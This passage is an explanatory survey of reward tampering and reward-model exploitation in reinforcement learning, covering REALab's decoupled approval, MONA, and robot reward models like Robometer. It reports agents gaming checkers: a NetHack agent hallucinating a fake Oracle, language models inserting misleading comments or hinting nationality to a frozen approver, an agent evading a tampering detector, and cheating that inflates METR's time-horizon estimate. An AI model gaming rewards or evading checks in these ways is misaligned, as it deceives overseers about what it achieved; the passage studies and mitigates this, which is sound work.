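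The detector raised average success on LIBERO from 60.9 to 63.7 percent, but on one of the three groups of tasks it lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 percent. The team attributes the drop to a penalty that was too weak for those tasks. A stronger penalty gave 66.2 percent on them.

*WoVR+* shortens the imagined part of each attempt. In a four-stage phone-packaging task, imagined attempts start from recorded images at the beginning of each stage, so the generator never has to continue from images it generated for earlier stages. Each stage also has its own success check. Success on the full task rose from 30 to 75 percent.

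### Checkers within the agent's reach

An agent that works with files, web pages and code can train in the same kind of environment it will later work in. Interconnects calls this "sim=real". Such an agent may be able to keep using exploits it learned in training, whereas a robot loses its simulator exploits when it enters the physical world.

A program that checks for success in a video game can go wrong by reading the wrong variable. In another case described by Dharna and colleagues, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives at least four levels down. The checking program counted 40 percent of attempts as successes, an unprecedented rate, but the agent never left the first level.

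The agent had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate. Every monster on the screen then changes appearance at each step, and one beside the player often ends up looking like the Oracle. The checking code looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the player, so it reported success. Checking the monster's real identity, which the game presumably stores, would have avoided this. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick, so a checker that has never failed may only have been tested on weaker agents.

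A Minecraft agent found a similar gap. It could close a menu at the right moment to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward code counted the item, but the agent could not use it to make anything else. Longer tasks made tampering more rewarding in the example of the sensor and the lamp, but they make it less rewarding in Minecraft, because later rewards require real tools. An agent that has already learned to earn those later rewards therefore has little reason to use the trick.

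Language models can mislead a checker with text. Pourcel and colleagues had one language model write programming puzzles and another label the skills each puzzle required, to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In one test, the first model added comments listing skills the code didn't need, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. The collection appeared varied, although much of the code was simple and unrelated to its labels. The team fixed this by giving the second model only the code.

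Cheating can also distort estimates of what a model can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheated attempts were not counted as successes, and more than 270 hours if they were. METR did not consider either figure robust.

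### Which cases are tampering?

In the earlier test, we restore the measuring equipment and take the reading again, changing nothing else. The humanoid's feet would still be off the ground and the seeker would still have found the hiders, so neither had tampered. Box surfing is gaming in a broad sense, because the designers wanted strategies to respect ordinary physics and their reward function didn't require them to.

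In NetHack, by contrast, the Oracle and the reward both disappear if we end the character's hallucination and check again. This is tampering, even though it happened inside a simulator, because the agent changed the display that the checking code relied on. The phantom items in Minecraft are tampering for the same reason. So even when the reward code is outside the simulated world, it must read only variables that the agent can't change except by doing the task.

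Imagined successes are harder to categorize. The generator and the classifier are both frozen while the policy trains, so restoring them changes nothing, and the error counts as misreading. But the policy's actions help produce the false frames, which the generator then uses to produce later ones. If the generated frames are considered part of the measuring equipment, this could reasonably be called tampering.

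| Case | Type | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Gliding humanoid, regrowing shields | Gaming | A better formula, since isolation does not help |
| Box surfing, ramps pushed through walls | Gaming through faulty physics | Corrected physics, and trials outside that simulator |
| Imagined successes | Misreading, on the stricter view | Regular trials outside the world model, with success judged from real outcomes |
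| False Oracle, phantom items | Tampering | Reward code that reads stored facts instead of what the game displays |
| Misleading comments in code | Misreading | A judge that sees only the code |
| Changes to a checking program or its records | Tampering | A checker on a separate machine that the agent cannot write to or reach over a network |

Even a checker on a separate machine has to read the files the agent produced, just as a camera over a bin has to point at the robot's workspace. Running the checker separately keeps the agent from changing it, but the agent still controls its input.

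## What happens when a simulated reward must pass through objects the agent can move?

Researchers can also build a simulator whose reward is as open to tampering as a real-world sensor. A DeepMind team did this in 2020 with REALab. They trained one agent on a reward read from simulator state and another on the same reward after it had passed through blocks in the simulated world. The first agent did its task, but the second learned to move the blocks and did very little of the task.

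### A reward stored as a distance

In REALab, the agent steers an avatar through a 3D world, sees what the avatar sees, and has a fixed time to collect apples. Kumar and colleagues removed the reward that a simulator normally returns after each action, so the learning algorithm has to read the reward from a *register* inside the simulated world. A register is an object or small group of objects that stores a number as a physical property. In the main experiments, each register consists of a base block and an offset block, and the distance between them encodes the number.

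The *feedback provider* writes its answer to the register, and the learning algorithm has no other source of feedback. REALab also has *meters*, which researchers use to measure how well the agent really did, but not to train it.

If the blocks sit on a line with the base block at 0, the provider sends each number by placing the offset block at that position, and the learning algorithm reads the offset block's position minus the base block's. The avatar can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, but moving the base block corrupts every later one.

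| What the agent does | Reading after the provider writes 1 | Reading after the provider then writes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the blocks alone | 1 | 0 |
| Pushes the offset block 5 units further out | 6 | 0 |
| Pushes the base block 5 units the other way | 6 | 5 |

Each new write puts the offset block in its correct position, which undoes the first kind of push. Nothing returns the base block to 0, so a single push adds 5 to every later reading, much as turning the sensor towards the lamp raised the reward at every later step. Putting the base block back would lower the readings, so pushing it is tampering by the earlier test.

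A simulated reward channel is simpler than one in a laboratory. When the provider computes the reward from simulator state, the agent can't give it false information about the apples and can only corrupt the number on its way to the learning algorithm. A real robot could also give false input to the camera that produces the number. The simpler channel lets researchers measure corruption exactly, as the difference between the number the provider writes and the number the learning algorithm reads.

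### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues ran their main experiment on a task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each. A locked room contains a large apple worth 10, and its door opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode (a single attempt at the task), so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first, then open the door and take the large one.

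Most of the agents trained for 8 hours, or about 100 million simulation steps, but the agent that learned from rewards in a register trained for 24 hours. The team tested the finished policies over 5,000 episodes and averaged the results of two training runs (seeds). An episode counted as tampering if the number in the feedback register ever differed by more than 10 from the number written there.

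| Source of feedback and learning method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward read directly from simulator state | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from a register, standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval read from a register, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval read from a register, decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The most important comparison here is between the first two rows. The task, the basic agent design, and the reward the provider computed were the same in both, and only the route from the provider to the learning algorithm differed. An average of 14.8 equals the reward from the large apple and about five small ones, while an average of 1.0 equals the reward from one small apple.

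By its own readings, the second agent earned returns on a scale roughly 300 times larger than those of the agent rewarded from state. Uesato and colleagues believe that these large returns made training unstable, which would explain why this agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percent across three seeds. The rate varied by less than 3 percent for the other agents. The 78 percent figure is therefore rough, but this variation is far too small to explain the gap between 78 and 6 percent.

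A threshold of 10 is quite high, given that the large apple is worth 10. An agent could add 5 to every reading for a whole episode without it counting as tampering. The true return is a useful second check, because an agent that spends its time on the blocks is not collecting apples.

An agent trained with a penalty for detected tampering still tampered in 84 percent of episodes. It learned to evade the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time.

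### Scoring one action while taking another

The last two rows of the table use a different kind of feedback, called *approval*. An approval score measures how good an action would be in the current situation, including its long-term consequences, while a reward measures what has just happened. Because the score already covers the future, the algorithm can set the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero and maximise only the next score, which researchers call *myopic* optimisation.

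Suppose an agent can choose between an honest action, with an approval of 1, and a tampering action, with an approval of 0, that adds 5 to whatever feedback arrives. With ordinary learning, the agent receives a score for the action it has just taken. The honest action scores 1 and tampering scores $0 + 5 = 5$, so the agent learns to tamper even though the provider disapproves of it.

In *decoupled approval*, a method that Uesato and colleagues proposed, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the provider to score the other, which is called the query. The algorithm uses the score to adjust the probability of the query, and learns nothing directly about the action the agent carried out.

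If each action has even odds, the four combinations are equally likely:

| Query | Feedback if the agent acts honestly | Feedback if the agent tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest action | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Tampering action | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Tampering still inflates the feedback, but it raises both queries' scores equally, so the honest action keeps its lead of 1. This holds for any probability $p$ of tampering, because the average scores are $1 + 5p$ and $5p$.

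Uesato and colleagues compare decoupling to an agent that describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. Because the score comes before the action, the action can't corrupt it. Waiting for every score would be impractically slow, but decoupling has a similar effect without the delay.

The proof for policy gradients, a family of algorithms that adjust a policy's probabilities directly, follows the same reasoning. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ the probability of choosing query $k$ in state $s$. The algorithm changes $\theta$ in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, by an amount proportional to the feedback. If $\delta(s,k)$ is the true approval and $b$ is whatever the action taken adds to it, the average change is proportional to

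$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[b]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

We can factor out $\mathbb{E}[b]$ because $b$ depends on the action taken, and the agent chose the query independently of that action. The other factor is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so making one query more likely makes others less likely, and these effects cancel on average. This leaves the change that the algorithm would have made without tampering.

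In the example, let $\theta$ be a single number that makes the honest action more likely as it rises. At even odds, the gradient is 0.5 for the honest query and −0.5 for the tampering query. The average update is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(3.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5)(2.5) = 0.25,$$

the same as with the uncorrupted scores of 1 and 0. Ordinary learning gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.5)(5) = -1$, which pushes the policy towards tampering. The guarantee concerns averages, so a single update can still favour tampering by chance.

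A constant error is harmless here because it doesn't change which action scores higher, but it can matter in imitation learning, which the team also tried. There, the register held the number of the action that a demonstrator would take, so an error of 2 would turn action 3 into action 5. One imitation-learning method earned roughly half the return it earned without registers, and the other earned roughly a quarter.

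### How much of the improvement came from decoupling?

In Unlock Door, tampering fell from 78 percent with standard learning to 18 percent with ordinary approval, even without decoupling. Some of this drop came from myopia. The approval agent gathered apples as intended and tampered only when it came across a register, which it threw to raise its score before returning to the task. Myopia might therefore be enough to prevent tampering in a task where the best route never passes near the reward equipment.

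The approval agents also had better information, because each score took the future into account, so myopia can't explain all of the improvement. Decoupling then lowered the rate from 18 percent to 6 percent without reducing true return.

Decoupling was harder to apply to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Tampering fell from 26 percent with ordinary approval to 19 percent with decoupling, and to 12 percent once the team added a correction. The correction deals with the fact that the query and the action, though independent at any one moment, both depend on the current estimates, which change during training. While the estimates favour tampering, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering. Queries about tampering therefore tend to receive inflated feedback, while queries about honest actions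 tend not to.

Uesato and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two actions, a desired one with an approval of 1 and a corrupting one with an approval of 0 that added 10 to the feedback. Their correction gives larger updates to queries that the agent was unlikely to choose. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting estimates, the corrected algorithm favoured the desired action on more than 80 percent of steps. The uncorrected version did so in only 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning in none. So an agent can learn to tamper through correlation alone, even though querying the corrupting action does not inflate the feedback.

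The policy-gradient version also did well on 1,000 small, randomly generated tasks in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. It reached at least 80 percent of the approver's true return in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35 percent.

### When the corruption depends on the question

All of these guarantees assume that tampering changes the feedback by the same amount for every query. A button that adds 5 points to every score fits this assumption. Uesato and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings. They single out *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the score specifically for queries about the same action. For example, a robot might persuade its supervisor to rate persuading supervisors highly.

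Suppose tampering adds 5 only when the query is also about tampering. The honest query then has an average score of 1, and the tampering query averages $5p$, where $p$ is again the probability that the agent tampers. When $p$ is 0.5, for example, the tampering query averages 2.5. An agent that starts with $p$ below 0.2 is therefore pushed towards honesty, while one that starts above 0.2 is pushed towards tampering.

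The team suspects that something like this helped in REALab, where the assumption does not strictly hold. One possible reason is that the agent's query also passes through a register, so moving that register's blocks could change the query as well as the answer. The low tampering rates in Unlock Door are evidence that the method can tolerate some violation of the assumption, but not of how much.

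Other kinds of tampering defeat decoupling completely. If the agent jams the register so that it always shows the same number, the feedback contains no information about any action, so no learning algorithm can recover what the provider wanted.

### What the experiment took for granted

The agent rewarded from simulator state also moved the register blocks in 6 percent of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. We can attribute this to the avatar bumping into the blocks as it chased apples. Kumar and colleagues therefore measure tampering against the rate of such a baseline agent instead of against zero. By this standard, decoupled approval with policy gradients removed all the tampering that the experiment could detect. The agent did not learn to protect its feedback, because the approver did not discourage tampering and the agent had no reason to avoid the blocks.

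A larger concession is the approver, a network taken from the agent that had trained on the true reward. It scored each action by that agent's estimate of future reward, minus the average estimate over all actions. The approval in Unlock Door therefore came indirectly from simulator state. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from good judgments sent through a channel it can corrupt, but those judgments came from a source that does not exist on a real table.

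On a real robot, people would have to make these judgments, and 100 million judgments at one per second would take more than three years. Uesato and colleagues point out that other approval-based algorithms had learned the Atari game Bowling from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so far fewer judgments could be enough. But a person can't easily say whether a small change in motor voltage is a good idea, and decoupling makes this harder because the person must judge actions that the robot doesn't take. Scoring larger actions, such as "pick up the cup", would be more natural. But a single action of that size could contain a whole sequence of tampering, which is a reason to use decoupling as well as myopia.

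The results also depended on how the team trained the approver. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the team penalised the approver for any gap between the true and observed reward, which taught it to avoid tampering. Every agent that learned from its approval tampered in 1 to 3 percent of episodes, with or without decoupling, while agents trained by standard learning tampered in 68 percent. Other approvers on this task had not learned to avoid tampering. They tampered often, and so did the agents trained on their approval. The team could penalise the approver only because it could read the true reward.

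The placement of the registers also mattered, because agents missed them when the researchers put them too far away. An agent that never finds the registers won't tamper with them, but we can't infer from this what it would do if it found them. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", a unit test being a small check on one part of a program. An algorithm that produces tampering agents in REALab has a real fault, but one that passes may still produce them with different blocks, in different rooms or at a different level of skill.

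### Later work on the same problem

The Unlock Door results are from 2020 and concern agents that learned everything about their world by trial and error. When Kumar, Uesato and colleagues shared drafts of both papers on the forum LessWrong, they described REALab as their internal platform, which may be one reason later researchers built their own environments. One reader of the drafts liked the idea of putting feedback inside the world but was nervous about relying on a handwritten model of reliable feedback.

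In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combined approval with myopia. They trained language models so that each step earned only its own reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later. They regard decoupled approval as similar to their method but with "stronger assumptions". Their method removes the incentive to set up tampering for later, but because it has no separate query, it does not remove the incentive to tamper within a single step. It worked in two language tasks and in Camera Dropbox, a small grid world in which the agent can block a camera's view.

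They also found a case where approval failed. In one task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, and the lending decision then had to be based on the rewritten text. The task was built so that decisions that used nationality scored higher. The team tried having a frozen model finish the task and using its score as the approval. The model being trained learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints. This had not happened when approval was based on an overseer's view of the step. The approver in Unlock Door had also learned from outcomes, but those were scored by the true reward.

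In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) cite REALab and make the same basic comparison, with ten seeds instead of two. They tested agents in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with an added false source of reward. In one robot task, the arm could earn 50 points by pressing a hidden button, which it did by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Agents trained on the observed reward learned to exploit the false rewards, while those trained on the true reward did the intended task.

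Their remedy examines each new experience before the agent learns from it:

1. The algorithm compares the reward it has just observed with the reward that its own model predicted. If the two are close, it accepts the experience.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains one copy with the experience and the other without it.
3. It scores the behaviour of both copies with the agent's *current* estimates of reward and value, which it freezes for the purpose.
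4. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

A copy that has learned to sit on a hidden button does poorly when judged by an agent that still values moving the arm to its target, so the algorithm discards the experience. Agents trained with this filter performed about as well as those trained on the true reward.

The filter depends on the agent already having sensible standards. Opryshko and colleagues first trained the agent in a safe version of each grid world, without the false reward. In the one grid world where they varied the length of this training, the filter had no effect when they skipped it. In another, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and the filter worked only when the team supplied a model of the world that the bucket did not affect. As with the approver in Unlock Door, some part of the system needed access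 to uncorrupted information.

Two further papers tested the incentive itself by giving agents a ready-made action for tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used rewards modelled on bodily needs, which can be satisfied but can't rise beyond a limit. In one comparison, all 20 agents solved the task when they could not tamper, but only 1 of 20 did when they could. In another, the number fell from 20 to 0, so limiting the reward did not remove the problem. The paper also worked out the best possible policy for three versions of the reward. Each policy tampered once or twice and still reached the goal within 13 steps, so tampering doesn't have to keep an agent from solving the task, though it did for nearly all the trained agents.

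*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studied an internal reward meant to help agents explore. On a puzzle in which the agent must find a key and open a door, adding a free action that reset the reward signal cut the number of successful agents from 20 to 4 out of 20. The agents with the reset action collected slightly more internal reward per episode (0.637 compared with 0.592), just below the maximum of about 0.640. These agents could tamper with the reward using a single action from the start, whereas the agents in REALab had to discover that moving a block increased their reward.

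## What happens when camera images replace simulator state as the source of reward?

A robot that gets its reward from camera images usually improves at its task, but it may also improve at behavior that only looks like the task on camera. The agents in REALab had to move blocks to raise their readings, whereas a robot with a camera can gain undeserved reward when the images are misread, without touching any equipment.

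### Success classifiers and human queries

The simplest approach is to train a success classifier once and reward the robot with the probability of success that it outputs for each image. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this fails. During practice, the robot reaches situations that the training images don't cover, and the policy learns to seek out those that the classifier mistakes for success. To rule this out in advance, the engineer would need images of failure from every situation the robot could reach.

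Singh and colleagues instead had a person check a few of the robot's own images during training:

1. The user supplies example images, including 80 of success for each real-world task, and the algorithm trains a first classifier.
2. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps, with $\log p$ as its reward.
3. The algorithm takes the image with the highest $p$ since the last query and asks the person whether it shows success.
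4. The answer joins the training examples, the algorithm updates the classifier, and the robot goes back to practising.

A more common approach is to ask about the images the classifier is least sure of. The team found that this worked poorly because the aim was to remove false positives, not to classify every image correctly. Only an image with a high $p$ can be a false positive, and the policy tries to reach those images.

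The team also used an earlier method called VICE, which treats images from the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. A state that the robot visits often then loses its high score unless it resembles the pictures of success. A robot arm learned three tasks, with these success rates over 10 trials each:

| Task | Classifier trained once | Human queries | VICE | VICE with human queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
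| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Each task took 25 to 75 queries and one to four hours of practice. Exploitation may not explain every zero in the table, because a classifier that gave the robot too little guidance could have produced the same result. In simulation, agents that received a correct reward, but only on success, also failed in most runs of two of the three tasks. The person in step 3 also judges from a camera image and could be fooled, as human judges once were by a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

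### How current reward models score a video

A classifier built for one task can't be reused for another. Roboticists now also use *vision-language models*, networks trained on both images and text. They take a video and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer" and return a score, so one model can provide rewards for many tasks.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains two models to grade a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Most robot recordings show successes, so the team had to create failures for training. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. On 2,831 examples that people had checked, the larger model was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, the smallest error of the 22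 models compared.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that takes eight video frames and estimates, for each one, the progress made so far, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete. It learned to estimate progress from successful recordings, which were labeled as if progress were steady, so the sixth of eight frames has the label 0.75. Such labels don't work for failed attempts, so the team also trained the network to pick the better of two videos, such as a success and a failure at the same task, or a recording and the same recording partly rewound. Other pairs taught it to assign no progress when a video shows a different task from the one being scored.

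A third model, SOLE-R1, uses simulator state in its training. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, took simulated recordings and had software measure how far the gripper was from the object and how far the object was from its goal. The software combined the two distances into one and converted it to progress. If the combined distance fell from 40 cm to 10 cm during a recording, a frame at 20 cm would get

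$$\frac{40 - 20}{40 - 10} \approx 0.67.$$

Real recordings have no coordinates, so the team used the order of the frames instead. SOLE-R1 learned to write a short description of what had changed and then estimate progress from the images. Its training relied partly on exact positions, but it has only the video when it rewards a robot, so it can make mistakes that code reading the coordinates would not.

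Schroeder and colleagues report that policies trained on scores from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro quickly learned to score well without achieving the task. With the reward model SOLE-R1 as the only source of reward, robots that began with random movements succeeded at 24 of 40 tasks, most of them simulated. With each of the other reward models tested, robots succeeded at fewer than 10.

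RoboReward and Robometer also report training existing policies further on physical arms. The first two rows below come from RoboReward (Lee and colleagues) and the last two from Robometer (Liang and colleagues). Each success rate is based on 20 trials.

| Task | Before training | Human reward | Robometer | RoboReward | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 75% | – | 50% | 10% |
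| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | – | 80% | 45% |
| One-stage task | 20% | – | 85% | 55% | – |
| Two-stage task | 20% | – | 70% | 20% | – |

Learned rewards can work on real robots, but a person's judgment worked better in both tasks where the researchers tried it. On the drawer task, the difference was only two trials out of 20.

Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's weaker results to false positives. RoboReward often gave the top grade to an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object. The software also used this grade to decide when an attempt had succeeded, so it ended these attempts early and the policy learned to repeat the mistake.

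The wording of the instruction can also change the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) kept each robot video fixed and rephrased its instruction without changing the meaning. In the hardest of three tests, one general-purpose model gave 61 percent of the videos both a failing and a passing grade, depending on the phrasing. The larger RoboReward model did so for 11 percent, though it may have been helped by the videos coming from RoboReward's own benchmark.

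### Changing only the source of reward

Success rates don't show what happens in the attempts that fail. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the failures by training the same policy on different rewards, then using simulator state to record what each version did. They are a different team from the one behind the 2024 work on human-in-the-loop learning, despite the shared surnames.

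In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. If the arm fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure. The initial policy, trained on demonstrations without any reward, succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1 percent.

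The team then trained copies of this policy with reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts each. Some copies received a reward computed from simulator state, equal to the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Others received Robometer's probability of success at the last of eight frames from a separate reward camera. All copies trained on the same drawers with the same learning algorithm.

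| | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, physical arm | Wrong drawer, physical arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on simulator state | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |

After training with either reward, the arm opened the right drawer more often. With Robometer, it also opened the wrong drawer more often, and this happened in all five training runs. With simulator state, wrong-drawer openings rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

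The last two columns come from a real arm and cabinet, with 120 trials in each row. The arm ran policies trained entirely in simulation, so the physical camera supplied no reward. The real robot repeated a mistake that Robometer had rewarded in simulated images. The difference between 24.2 and 10.0 percent is uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three trained on simulator state.

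Training on RoboReward had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Liang and colleagues' own recipe for using Robometer, which rewards progress and ends the attempt once the probability of success passes 0.6, raised them by 5.7 and 11.1 points. In a related set of drawer attempts, the 0.6 threshold would have passed 89 percent of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73 percent of the real successes.

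### How good accuracy hid the problem

Robometer would have passed the check an engineer would normally run on a reward model before using it. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect reward model gets 1 and random scoring gets 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850.

That figure combines two very different kinds of failure. The 512 attempts contained 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, in which the arm mostly achieved little. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914. Between successes and wrong-drawer failures, its AUROC was 0.539, close to a coin toss. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

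$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

The easy cases make up 83 percent of the failures, so they largely determine the result. A reward model that guessed at random on every wrong-drawer failure would have scored almost as well.

Luo's team tested what Robometer's scores depend on by scoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. When the instruction named the top drawer instead of the middle one, videos of the middle drawer opening still averaged 0.75, while videos of the top drawer opening averaged 0.60. So Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. Its training pairs included videos of different tasks, and the team recommends adding videos of the same action on a different object in the same scene.

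These results complicate a finding by Lee and colleagues, who reported a strong correlation ($r = 0.83$) in simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the performance of policies trained on it. They concluded that accuracy on recordings is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness. It can be a good guide to success rates, which also rose in the drawer experiment, but it does not reveal the wrong-drawer problem.

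### Which outcomes become more common

Training can increase wrong-drawer failures even though they score slightly lower than successes, because they only have to score higher than the attempts they replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, and 0.32 for all attempts.

We can make this precise with *KL-regularised optimisation*, which looks for a policy with a high average score but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $p_0(\tau)$ is how often the initial policy produces an attempt $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ is that attempt's score, the best policy produces it with frequency

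$$p_\beta(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

The new frequency is thus proportional to the old frequency times $e^{r/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation.

Take the initial frequencies from the drawer task and some invented scores, 0.6 for success and for the wrong drawer and 0.1 for everything else, with $\beta = 0.5$:

| Outcome | Old frequency | Score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Old frequency × $e^{r/\beta}$ | New frequency |
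|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 30.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.468 | 24.9% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.839 | 44.7% |

The last column divides each product by the total of the products, 1.878. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer failures both grow, while the share of other failures shrinks. If wrong-drawer failures scored 0.1 like the other failures, successes would rise to 36.1 percent and wrong-drawer failures would fall to 10.9 percent. The faulty score therefore leads to more wrong-drawer failures and fewer successes.

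More training does not fix this, because as long as the two outcomes have equal scores, their rates grow by the same factor and the ratio between them stays at 17.2 to 14.1. Even if training eliminated every other failure, the success rate could not exceed 55 percent.

The problem gets worse if opening the wrong drawer scores even slightly higher than success. If the wrong drawer scored 0.65, the success rate would still rise at first, to 29.6 percent at $\beta = 0.5$ and 42.0 percent at $\beta = 0.1$, and an engineer who stopped there would see only the improvement. At $\beta = 0.02$, the success rate would fall to 9.1 percent, and nearly all the other attempts would open the wrong drawer.

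Luo and colleagues saw this collapse in a smaller experiment, where learning was limited to choosing among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered the arm. In two runs with one of the learning algorithms, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

The formula is only an approximation for the main experiment, because training a whole network can also create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. The team reweighted the initial policy's 512 attempts by their actual Robometer scores and chose $\beta$ to match the gain in score that training had achieved. The formula then gave increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for the wrong drawer, fairly close to the measured increases of 10.0 and 10.2 over eight runs.

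A stronger test is to predict the result before training. In a second task, the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. The team predicted that training would increase decoy stacks if the decoy was in the second position, but not if the cubes were swapped. Decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts with the decoy in the second position, and fell from 18 percent to zero with the cubes swapped. A third prediction, for training that mixed near-red and blue decoys, also held.

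Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that an engineer can run before training. The engineer runs the initial policy a few hundred times, sorts the attempts by outcome, and compares the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the attempts those failures could replace. The check was right in all nine of the team's main studies, and the team ran it before training in seven of them. On a physical robot, a person would have to sort the videos, which is feasible for a few hundred attempts.

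The check can only find failures that someone has thought to look for. The evidence also comes from two tasks, each with a distractor object in view, so we can't tell from these experiments how often this happens in ordinary robot training.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

The team also found a way to repair the reward without retraining Robometer. After each simulated attempt, the software does the following for each of the eight frames:

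1. It restores the simulator state saved at that moment.
2. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and leaves the robot and the named objects as they were.
3. It renders a new image from the reward camera.

Robometer then scores the eight new images. Even if the arm opened the upper drawer, the images show that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt earns no credit for moving it. The average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only slightly.

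Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on simulator state. On the physical arm, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, down from 24.2 percent with the original Robometer reward. In the stacking task, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent.

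A simpler rule withheld the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. The initial policy had nudged another drawer by more than that in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule cut the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair doesn't require anyone to label the attempts, but it requires simulator state. Only a simulator can recreate a past image with the drawer back in its earlier position and everything else unchanged. An engineer training on a real cabinet could not use the repair in this form, because there is no saved state to restore.

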